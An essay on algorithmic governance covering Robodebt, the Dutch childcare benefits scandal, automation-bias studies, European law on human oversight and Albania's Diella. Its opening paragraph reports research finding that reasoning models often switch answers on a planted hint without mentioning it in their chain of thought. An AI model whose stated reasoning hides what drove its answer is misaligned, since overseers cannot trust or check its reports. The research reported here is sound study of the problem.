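Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Much of their work concerns the "chain of thought", the step-by-step reasoning many models write before they answer. One common test is to ask a multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint the second time that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer but its reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers found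 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25 percent of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. Both models are now old, so the figures illustrate the problem but may not describe today's chatbots.

Such figures also depend on who or what decides whether a passage counts as mentioning the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) makes this point about the classifiers researchers use for this. *Lie to Me* (2026), which tests open models, makes its prompts, raw outputs and faithfulness labels public, so other researchers can judge the same answers.

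*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without stating the hint. This is plausible up to a point, because every explanation leaves things out. A person explaining why she bought a house may not mention the weather on the day she saw it. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) proposes a test based on intervention, which generally means changing a supposed cause and seeing whether the result changes. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) aims to train models to explain themselves more faithfully.

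An unfaithful letter can still help the applicant. If it gives her income as the reason, she can compare her income with the legal limit, even if the model's decision depended on something else. But the decision may have depended on something the office could never defend, such as her nationality, and the respectable reason in the letter would hide this. Officials can also hide their real reasons, but a court can question them under oath, and a colleague may remember what they said at the time.

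The office could largely avoid the problem by deciding cases with a fixed rule and using the chatbot only to explain the rule. Staff could then check the letter against the rule. This gets harder if the system gathers information and takes a series of actions. Timcke (2025) worries particularly about such "agentic" AI because even its developers may struggle to follow its reasoning. In Timcke's view, democratic power needs sufficient justification, as well as equality before the law and the consent of the governed.

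### The case for algorithmic decisions

On a mixed account of legitimacy, the advantages of algorithms also count. Danaher points out that algorithms already predict better than human experts in some fields. If an audit program brings in money for schools and hospitals, people who value those services have a reason to put up with some opacity.

Danaher also takes a procedural argument for automation from the legal scholar Tal Zarsky. Officials who decide whom to search or investigate may be biased against minorities without realising it. Zarsky argues that a computer-driven process limits their discretion and so "protects minorities and other weaker groups". He suggests that some people dislike automation because they belong to a privileged majority and expect human officials to favour them.

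Danaher does not fully endorse this argument. People have to translate a problem into steps and then into code, and their biases can enter at either stage, but he thinks careful developers may be able to filter some of them out. A program's bias can also be easier to find than a person's, since an auditor can run the same file through the program a thousand times, changing only the applicant's name.

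Cary Coglianese, writing with David Lehr and later with Alicia Lai, is another prominent defender of government algorithms. According to Pamuk, Coglianese and Lehr hold that American administrative law does not require an intuitive connection between the facts a program uses and the decision it reaches. Pamuk agrees that algorithms can meet existing standards of due process fairly easily, but considers those standards too low for a democracy. A program can therefore be lawful and still fail Danaher's test. Defenders can reply that many human decisions would fail it too.

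Automation could also make bribery harder, which is the attraction of Albania's plan to use AI in public procurement. A program has no relatives whose companies it might favor. However, someone still chooses the criteria and enters the data, and a briber may target that person instead.

### Officials who can say no

In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), Michael Livermore makes the argument about friction that Lider adapted. He accepts that better design could fix many cases of bias and opacity. But his objection would apply even to a flawless algorithm, which would still carry out orders that officials might have questioned or delayed.

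Livermore uses "algocracy" for systems in which algorithms support genuinely human institutions, and "algoarchy" for systems in which algorithms have removed the places where people can resist. A human in the loop is no safeguard if she sits alone clicking "approve". She needs colleagues to argue with and a realistic chance of stopping a decision.

He considers some uses defensible, such as automated procurement in Albania, because corruption is a recognised problem there. But even procurement can be political. An official who gives a contract to his brother is corrupt, but one who directs work to a newly settled community may be helping it become part of public life. A program designed to prevent favouritism may be unable to distinguish the two. Automating disability benefits might make decisions faster and more consistent but remove the caseworker's power to respond to what a claimant has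 lived through.

Some of the replies to Danaher don't answer this objection, because a fully transparent program can still carry out a bad order. But the caseworker who quietly delays a cruel order can also delay the claim of someone she dislikes, which is the kind of discretion that worries Zarsky. Friction protects people when it slows the state's efforts to punish or exclude them, but harms them when it delays a payment they need for rent.

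Chatbots sometimes refuse requests, such as when voters ask them to recommend a candidate, which complicates Livermore's claim that algorithms always obey. A government chatbot might also refuse to draft an unlawful order. But developers largely decide what a chatbot refuses, so the power to refuse would move from a civil servant to a company.

### Doubts about resistance

Morozov wants citizens to politicise the problem and sabotage the systems. Danaher doubts that this would work, because data collection is so common that people stop noticing it. Their lives and work also depend on the phones and accounts that supply the data.

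His more important doubt is moral. Dismantling an audit program might restore some public understanding, but it might also let tax evaders keep money that would have paid for public services. It might also hand decisions back to biased officials. This is a good reason not to oppose every algorithm, but a weak reason not to oppose particular ones. A city could keep a program that schedules refuse collection and abolish one that decides which families to investigate.

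### Review, enhancement and watching the watchers

If resistance would mean giving up too much, governments could keep the algorithms and also keep people involved in some way. Danaher examines four such accommodations. The most familiar is human review. When he wrote, a European directive gave people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. American legal scholars had proposed giving people notice of an automated decision, a hearing where they could examine the evidence and the program's logic, and an appeal to an impartial judge.

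Danaher doubts that review is enough, even if the reviewers are diligent. A reviewer can't assess reasoning that nobody can interpret. If the law allowed only systems that experts can interpret, ordinary citizens and judges would still depend on those experts, so rule by experts, or epistocracy, would replace algocracy. This second objection may ask too much of review. A judge in a medical negligence case also relies on doctors, but she can hear from both sides' experts and have them respond to each other.

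The second accommodation is to improve people's minds with drugs, implants or other biomedical technology. Danaher argued in 2013 that such enhancement could make public decisions more legitimate, but here he objects that modest enhancement would raise people only to about the level of the cleverest humans, who can't follow a program that sifts billions of data points either. Modest enhancement could still spread expertise more evenly. Combined with a law that permitted only systems the best human minds can understand, it might address both algocracy and epistocracy. But the technology would have to exist, reach everyone and be accompanied by a lot of public education.

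The third is "sousveillance", or watching from below. Its advocates want citizens to use cameras and other devices to record the authorities that monitor them. A claimant who records an interview can prove that an official was rude or misquoted her, but this extra data doesn't help her understand how a program weighed her records.

### A personal assistant for everyone

The fourth accommodation is to give every citizen a personal AI assistant that could help her understand the other algorithms affecting her life, so she would no longer need to rely on an expert elite to understand them. This was still mostly a proposal in 2016, but people can now paste a benefits letter into a chatbot and ask what it means.

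Danaher raises three difficulties. Governments and large companies control the biggest data sets, so an individual's assistant would always have less information to draw on than theirs. Most people can't build an assistant themselves and would depend on whoever did. And having an assistant might not help them participate.

He supports the last point with an example from chess. After computers began to beat the best human players, people formed teams with computers, and by the accounts available to Danaher these teams played the best chess. Defenders of human–machine partnership took this as good news, but the strongest teams were not those whose human members understood chess best. Top players could be a liability because they were too inclined to second-guess the computer. If the best partners are those who defer to the computer, Danaher reasons, then giving everyone an AI assistant might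 hasten algocracy. People would become "recipients of the wisdom of our AI-assistants" and would no longer be agents who understand and shape their own lives.

Chess is an imperfect analogy for politics. When a human and a computer play chess as a team, the shared goal is checkmate, so the human loses nothing by deferring to the better player. A citizen and her AI assistant have no agreed goal unless she sets one, and she often has information about her own case that the assistant lacks. For example, if the assistant tells her that the office has miscounted her rent, she can check her lease.

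Whether a chatbot makes her more of an agent depends on how she uses it. Suppose the office turns down her claim in a letter she cannot follow. She asks a chatbot to explain the rule, spots the mistake about her rent and argues the point at a hearing. She has taken part in the decision more fully than she could have alone. Her neighbour tells the same chatbot to handle everything, and it files an appeal that he never reads. He may also win and be content, but he couldn't explain why the office reversed its decision.

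Even the first woman has a limited view of the office's program. Her chatbot can explain the published rules, but it has no access to a secret fraud score and may guess at the reasons behind it. If the guess sounds convincing, she might think she understands the decision when she doesn't.

Some philosophers would say that Danaher draws the line between a person and her tools in the wrong place. On the "extended mind" thesis, a notebook or an email archive can be part of someone's memory, so an assistant might be part of her understanding. Danaher replies that the thesis is controversial, and that legitimate participation needs conscious understanding anyway. Someone who uses a calculator gets the right answer without following the steps. He also considers physically merging people with computers, but finds this highly speculative. If everyone had to join one network to understand the algorithms,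 the separate individuals whose participation he wants to protect might no longer exist.

He ends the 2016 article rather pessimistically. The most promising option he finds is to combine a legal right of review with some form of enhancement, possibly including partnership with machines, but he doubts the enhancement will arrive in time.

His later work is more balanced. In *Toward an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), he considers the charges that assistants weaken people's minds and take away their autonomy, and finds some legitimate concerns but no decisive objection. *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy* (2020) argues that algorithmic governance can either liberate or enslave people. A good assistant could, for instance, spare someone hours of paperwork and leave her more time for the decisions she cares about, provided she still makes those herself.

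## Automated public decisions and the humans who check them

The best evidence that states have deferred to machines is older than today's chatbots. Australia and the Netherlands both used automated systems to look for errors and fraud in welfare payments, and both demanded money from large numbers of people who did not owe it. Australia took its staff out of most of the process, while Dutch officials still handled the cases themselves, so comparing the two helps show how much difference human involvement makes.

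### How Robodebt worked

Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, popularly known as "Robodebt", from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated it for ten months. The commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains how the scheme worked.

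People on income support had to report their earnings every fortnight, because each fortnight's benefit depended on that fortnight's earnings. Employers reported wages to the tax office, often as one figure for the whole year. The department had compared the two sets of figures for years, but it treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Staff examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply more detailed pay records.

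Under Robodebt, a mismatch could lead to a debt without any such investigation. The department sent the recipient a letter telling her to go online and explain the difference. If she didn't reply, couldn't supply acceptable details, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had given. It then treated the average as her income in each fortnight and recalculated her benefit. If this showed an overpayment, the department demanded the money back and could add a 10 percent penalty.

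Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in a year from thirteen fortnights of seasonal work at A$2,000 each. She earns nothing in the other thirteen fortnights, claims a benefit for them and correctly reports an income of zero. The software divides A$26,000 by 26 and treats the result, A$1,000, as her income for every fortnight, so she seems to have concealed A$1,000 each time she claimed.

The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. She was entitled to the full A$500, but the averaged figures put her entitlement at only A$50. The software therefore finds an overpayment of A$450 in each of thirteen fortnights, or A$5,850. The penalty raises this to A$6,435, although she owes nothing. Averaging would have given the right answer if she had earned the same amount every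 fortnight, but many people on benefits have irregular work.

The department had good reason to know this. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a 2014 analysis found that just over 95 percent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff calculated manually. Some of these people may have owed something, so the share of debts that were wholly false may have been lower. But it was a very bad result for a method the department was about to use on hundreds of thousands of files.

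### Letters that nobody answered

Averaging was very common, though the designers could say it was a last resort, since anyone could avoid it by producing payslips. About 60 percent of the people in the 2015 pilots did not respond to the department. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had been through the online system.

Some people never got the letter because the department used old addresses for people who had stopped claiming years earlier. Others could not find the evidence because the reviews went back about five years, the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had gone out of business. The department also deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. People who went online and confirmed a correct annual total got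 no warning that the software would spread it across fortnights, including those when they had not worked.

The old system would have caught many of these errors because staff had to look for the missing information. Robodebt gave this work to recipients, who often had less access to the information than the department did. Unlike the department, they had no legal power to demand pay records from employers.

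From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its staff had previously reviewed in a year. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that argued for a royal commission, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The department or its debt collectors pursued some 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million. When the government first announced refunds in 2020, it put the number of debts at about 470,000; one person could have several.

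The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after being pursued under the scheme, and was confident that these were not the only such deaths.

### Why averaging was unlawful

The Social Security Act 1991 based benefits on people's actual income in each fortnight, which served the purpose of supporting them when they had little or no money. Averaging annual income across fortnights was sometimes lawful. Staff had occasionally done it before Robodebt, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that their pay was steady. Without such evidence, an annual average shows very little about what a recipient earned in a particular fortnight, so it cannot establish that they owe a debt.

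To charge the penalty, the department had to conclude that the recipient had failed to report income as the law required, but the software inferred this failure from the same average that had produced the debt.

In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, warned that averaging might not be consistent with it. The Department of Human Services could have asked parliament to change the law, but that would have retrospectively changed the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier. Instead, the proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that the way the government assessed income would not change, and the committee approved it.

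### The people who noticed

Robodebt removed most of the staff who had checked individual debts, but many other people noticed the problem. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns inside the department in 2016 and emailed its head in January 2017. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, set aside some debts because an average could not prove anyone's income. The department recalculated those debts with other evidence but kept using income averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore.

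The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry in 2017. Officials initially withheld the 2014 legal advice, then handed it over with the false explanation that the scheme had since changed. The Ombudsman's report concluded that the system raised accurate debts from the available information, and ministers cited it for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. The Ombudsman also used the investigation as a case study in a paper about good automation, arguing that well-managed systems can make decisions more accurate and consistent. This may be true in general, but the office had relied on what the departments told it about Robodebt.

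In 2018 a law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that the averaging was not permissible. Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it.

Two recipients challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, brought by Madeleine Masterton, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling on averaging. In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income. The government then settled the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and the court declared that averaged data was not enough to prove a debt.

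On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averages alone. It closed the scheme in June 2020 and settled a class action that November. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The government had expected the scheme to save A$4.77 billion, but according to a summary by the Attorney-General's Department, it saved about A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million.

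Individual responsibility took longer to settle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at the other department in 2015, and that Serena Wilson, a senior official there, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found that the other four, including former minister Scott Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

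### Division by 26

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the lawyer Raymond Sun, who says Robodebt was not technically an AI system but thinks the key message of the Royal Commission's report is that "There should have been a human in the loop". Sun is clearly right that it was not AI, since the central calculation was a division that a clerk could do on paper.

His second point needs some qualification, because people took part in some versions of the scheme. Before the online system was ready, staff applied averaging manually, which already greatly increased the department's reliance on it. After the public outcry of early 2017, the minister Alan Tudge added a manual step before the calculation. Averaging was unlawful even when staff had to apply it, and the department still used it for between about 52 and 66 percent of debts over the next three financial years.

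Danaher doubted that human review could work when nobody can interpret a program's reasoning. Robodebt's method was easy to interpret, but the debt notices didn't explain it, so in Danaher's terms the problem was closer to hiddenness than to opacity. Once lawyers and journalists understood the method, they could see its flaws.

Most of what made the scheme wrongful therefore came from policy, law and management. Ministers wanted savings, officials concealed legal advice, and the department placed the burden of proof on people who could not meet it. But software made the scale of the scheme possible. The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments, which staff would have needed more than four decades to review at the old rate of 20,000 files a year. To investigate cases properly, the department would have had to choose the strongest ones, as it had before.

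### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the Dutch tax authorities adopted a "risk classification model" for childcare benefits in 2013. The model scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors. Its self-learning algorithm could change how it worked as it processed more cases, without a programmer specifying each change.

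One factor in the model was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and people without it got higher risk scores. The authorities suspended the benefits of parents the model selected and investigated them. An official then handled the case but had no access to the information behind the score, so she didn't know whether the model had flagged an application because of an implausible number of childcare hours or because of the parent's nationality.

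The parents knew even less. Officials asked them for more evidence of their entitlement but often refused to say what was missing or which information they thought was false. A parent could send in every document she had and still not know whether she had sent what the officials wanted.

The consequences for parents depended on harsh rules that did not come from the model. The authorities could immediately demand a large sum from a parent and label her a fraudster over a missing signature on a childcare contract or a late payment of her own contribution. For years they took an "all or nothing" approach, in which a parent who could not account for part of the cost might lose the whole benefit. The fraud unit also had to recover enough money to cover its own costs, which gave it a reason to pursue weak cases. The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Some parents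 lost their homes or jobs, and the scandal brought down the Dutch cabinet in January 2021.

Amnesty argues that including nationality in the algorithm reveals an assumption that foreigners are more likely to commit fraud. A correlation in past cases is a weak defence, because someone chose to include nationality, and the past cases depended on whom officials had decided to investigate. If officials had looked harder at foreign parents, they would have found more of those parents' mistakes.

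However, Amnesty calls the model a "small but important" aspect of the scandal, and some well-known cases began without it. *Unprecedented Injustice*, the 2020 report of the parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal, describes how a fraud team treated the clients of suspected childminding agencies as a group. In one investigation, the authorities stopped the benefits of hundreds of parents who used the same agency.

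### Two scandals with different causes

Without its software, Australia could still have averaged some people's incomes, but it could not have sent 20,000 letters a week with the staff it had, and most of the false debts would probably not have existed. Without theirs, the Dutch authorities could have chosen files another way and demanded the same ruinous repayments. Fewer foreign parents might have suffered, but the rule that turned a small mistake into a huge debt would have remained.

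The systems also affected decisions at different points. Robodebt's software calculated the debt, so its errors carried over into the demand for payment. The Dutch model only selected applications for review, and a good official could in principle have cleared an innocent parent at the next stage. But officials had scores they couldn't interpret, strict rules and an employer that needed to recover money, so their review gave innocent parents little protection.

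Both cases support a limited form of the third step of the argument about chatbots, because institutions gave the software's output real power by relying on it. But neither case shows officials passively obeying a machine they believed to be wiser than themselves. Many of the Australian officials had strong reasons to doubt the averages and defended them anyway.

### Do officials trust algorithms too much?

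Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It could explain why an official approves a bad recommendation even when her manager isn't pressuring her to. "Selective adherence" is a related tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. For example, an official might accept a high fraud score for an immigrant but carefully check the same score for someone she considers respectable.

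*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments that tested both. In the first, 605 participants made a simulated personnel decision about teachers. They received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

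The second experiment, with 904 participants, gave the same result and also tested for selective adherence. People followed the advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. In the third, with 1,345 civil servants, the researchers found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. They ran it shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which they suggested had made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

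This explanation is plausible, but the experiment could not test it because it had no comparable group of civil servants who had never heard of the scandal. The first result also doesn't rule out excessive deference, since people who defer equally to an algorithm and an expert might defer too much to both. An official with many files and a deadline may also behave differently from someone considering one hypothetical teacher.

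In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made simulated hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Their decisions showed less gender bias with the fair system, which suggests that making the system fair reduced discrimination more than human oversight did.

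In a trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted mistakes into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9 percent for those who received unaltered advice. All 44 had completed 20 hours of AI training and were free to ignore the advice.

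The trial used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and it studied doctors working through written cases rather than officials deciding on benefits. Newer models may make fewer mistakes of this sort, but people would not necessarily get better at catching those that remain, since someone who sees a wrong answer once a month gets little practice at spotting one.

### Officials who ignore the machine

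There is also good evidence of the opposite behaviour. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse see a risk score when they decide whether to investigate. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although they didn't know about the fault. They could compare the score with the details of the call and other records.

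This was probably better evidence about everyday oversight than most laboratory studies, because the staff were making real decisions. It also shows that a person can notice when a score doesn't fit the case if she has two things the Dutch officials lacked, independent information about the case and the authority to act on it.

But ignoring an algorithm is not always good. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Supporters hoped that judges would release more low-risk people. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that releases rose only slightly and that the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits.

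When an institution adopts an algorithm, its staff may defer to it too much, too little or in the wrong cases. Someone who accepts only the scores that confirm her prejudices may overrule the system often, which would look like independent judgment. To tell whether she is a useful check, her office would need to know whether her decisions are better when she disagrees with the system than when she agrees.

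### Green's case against human oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. They struggle to judge how good an algorithm's predictions are and when to override it.

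He thinks the policies can even make things worse, because a government can use a human's presence to justify a system it should not use at all. If the system then harms someone, the government can blame the official who approved the decision, although she had neither the information nor the time to question it. Those who bought or designed the system may escape blame.

Green would put the burden on institutions instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, for example by testing whether caseworkers catch the algorithm's errors. The public could then review the justification, and a democratic body would have to approve it.

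The Allegheny study suggests that he may be too pessimistic about front-line staff in some settings. But his proposal allows for this, since the county could present the study as evidence. His approach would also have helped with Robodebt, because the department would have had to disclose its 2014 comparison of averaged and manually calculated debts. The two differed in 95 percent of cases, which would have been hard to defend in public.

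Robodebt also reveals a weakness in the proposal. The scheme went through institutional review, but officials misled both the Cabinet committee that approved it and the Ombudsman who investigated it. Another review body would have had the same problem unless it could obtain the legal advice and test results itself.

The Royal Commission recommended that departments tell people in plain language when they automate decisions, give them a clear route to a review, and make business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. It also asked the government to consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. Terry Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that later reforms protect individuals better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of such schemes. He was a member of the appeals tribunal and criticised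 the legality of Robodebt in 2018, while it was still running.

### What European law requires

European laws rely partly on the human oversight that Green distrusts. Those laws did not apply in Australia, but the two cases are a useful test of how much they would protect people.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

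Under guidance from European data protection authorities, an agency cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions just by having an employee click "approve". The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract with the person scored. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a low score to someone whom a lender then refused a loan, and it argued that only the lender had made a decision. Under that argument, the person might have had no protection at either stage, since the agency would say that it did not decide and the lender would say that a human did. In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added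 that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough.

The early, automated version of Robodebt would have been an obvious case to challenge under Article 22. The department could have relied on the exception for decisions authorised by law, because Australian law let it use computers to make decisions. But that exception requires safeguards, and permission to use a computer does not include permission to calculate income unlawfully. A right to human intervention would have helped people who asked for it, if the human had looked for real pay records. After 2017 the department could have pointed to its manual step. If staff relied heavily on the software's average, an argument modelled on SCHUFA might then have been available. This would have been a new use of the judgment, which concerned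 a score that one company gave to another.

Even a successful Article 22 claim would not have fixed the calculation, because the department could have assigned a human to every file and told them to divide by 26. The old requirement to prove actual fortnightly income gave recipients much stronger protection, and the courts eventually enforced it without a special law on algorithms.

In the Dutch case, SCHUFA would have mattered more. Officials handled the files, so under a literal reading of "solely" the tax authorities could have argued that Article 22 did not apply. After SCHUFA, a parent could argue that the score was itself the decision if officials relied strongly on it when they suspended her benefit. She could also use the 2025 judgment to demand that they explain why her score was high, which could have exposed the use of nationality years earlier. But the judgments would not have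 helped parents whose cases began with a group investigation, and the authorities could still have applied their "all or nothing" rule.

The GDPR's ordinary rules already made the use of nationality unlawful. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authorities' processing of nationality data was unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined them €2.75 million. As recently as May 2026, a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

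### The AI Act's human overseers

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, specifies in more detail what a human overseer should be able to do. It classes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them, as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions specifically. The Act also requires the agency using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

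The Act would probably not have covered Robodebt's averaging, so Australia could have had a version of Article 14 in force and still sent the same letters. The Act's definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs, and is not meant to include software that only follows rules written entirely by people. A simpler system can therefore be exempt from duties that apply to a more sophisticated one, even if it harms more people.

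The Dutch model learned from data and concerned public benefits, so it is close to the kind of system the Act's drafters had in mind. Officials who could not see what a score was based on could hardly interpret it, which would have made the design hard to reconcile with Article 14. The Act's rules on data quality and its requirement that public bodies assess the effects on fundamental rights might also have led someone to question the nationality factor before the model was used. But even an official who fully understood the score would have had to apply the Dutch repayment rules.

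These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, including public benefits, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, a parent selected by a risk model will still have to rely mainly on the GDPR, discrimination law and her right of appeal.

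## Chatbots in government

Robodebt's software greatly affected people's lives, though it had no official title. Albania calls Diella its minister for artificial intelligence, but it is unclear what power comes with the title. Most government chatbots have no title. They draft letters, summarise meetings and answer questions about forms, and some of this work affects people's rights more than a cabinet seat does.

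### From help desk to cabinet

Diella began as a help-desk assistant on e-Albania, the portal through which Albanians use more than 1,200 public services. Enio Kaso, the director of AI at the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), helped design it with support from Microsoft and technology from OpenAI. In WBUR's *The world has its first AI government official* (2025), he says the project began in December 2023, when the assistant had no name. From April 2025 it could also issue documents. A user could ask for a marriage certificate, for example, and receive one with a digital seal within seconds.

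Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* reproduces the government's account of Diella. The government says Diella launched in January 2025 and had 972,000 interactions by that September. It also counts 36,000 documents with Diella's seal.

Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a member of his new cabinet on 11 September 2025. He promised that it would manage and award all public tenders and make them "100 percent" free of corruption, according to the Greek site Reporter. The site noted that the government had given no details of human oversight.

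Legally, the appointment gave a job to Rama rather than to the software. President Bajram Begaj signed one decree appointing Rama and another appointing his ministers, and both made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister" called Diella. Koha's *“Diella” speaks in the Assembly* reports that when the avatar addressed parliament later that month, Rama had to use his own speaking time, because the decree had made Diella one of his responsibilities. In the scripted speech, the avatar said it was hurt when people called it unconstitutional.

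### What Diella decides

Kaso told WBUR that the agency planned to use AI to draft each tender's terms of reference, which describe what the state wants to buy. AI would also estimate a maximum price from past contracts and from tax and customs data, and help set the criteria that bidders must meet. He stressed that responsibility would remain with the human "who accepts whatever Diella is suggesting".

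A chatbot's suggestions for a tender can affect which firms are able to compete. Suppose a ministry wants to hire forty buses, and the chatbot's draft requires bidders to own at least fifty. A firm that owns forty-five could do the job but would be excluded before any official compared prices. The official handling the tender can delete the requirement if she notices it and sees that it is unnecessary. If she accepts every draft without checking, she has in practice delegated part of the decision to the chatbot, even though she signs the contract herself.

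Choosing the winner of a tender would be a bigger step. Rama promised this in 2025, but the mission on the government's page does not mention it, listing instead easier access to services, digital documents and the use of AI in important sectors. In September 2026, Rama likewise told the United Nations that Albania had created Diella to make services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). The government's figures cover conversations and certificates, not tenders, so they are no evidence that Diella has awarded anything.

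Diella may come closest to making a decision when it issues a certificate, because the system delivers a sealed document without a clerk handling the citizen's request. This delegated decision is narrow, since the certificate only reproduces what is already in the register. In procurement, Diella gives advice, according to Kaso. Despite Diella's title of minister, binding authority belongs to the public body that signs the contract.

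### "A country of cousins"

Rama presents Diella as a way to fight corruption, a serious obstacle to Albania's plan to join the European Union by 2030. He told The New York Times that technology has no friends, does not accept coffee and does not fear reprisals. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reports that he called Albania "a country of cousins", where it is hard to keep dealings completely fair.

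The argument has some force, because an official who sets a price ceiling for her cousin's company can easily choose a generous one. A program that compares the ceiling with thousands of past contracts could make the excess obvious if someone outside the office sees the comparison. But Diella runs on systems that people control, and AKSHI, which built it, answers directly to the prime minister. Rama's joke that Diella is his daughter and "very loyal to her father" is hard to reconcile with the promise of impartiality.

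In December 2025, AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy were put under house arrest in a case brought by Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors. According to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*, the prosecutors accuse the two women of belonging to a structured criminal group and of violating the equal treatment of bidders. They suspect the women of using unlawful criteria to favour certain companies. They also accuse two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiri, of threatening rival bidders to make them withdraw their appeals. The prosecutors have seized assets worth €40 million from five of the accused.

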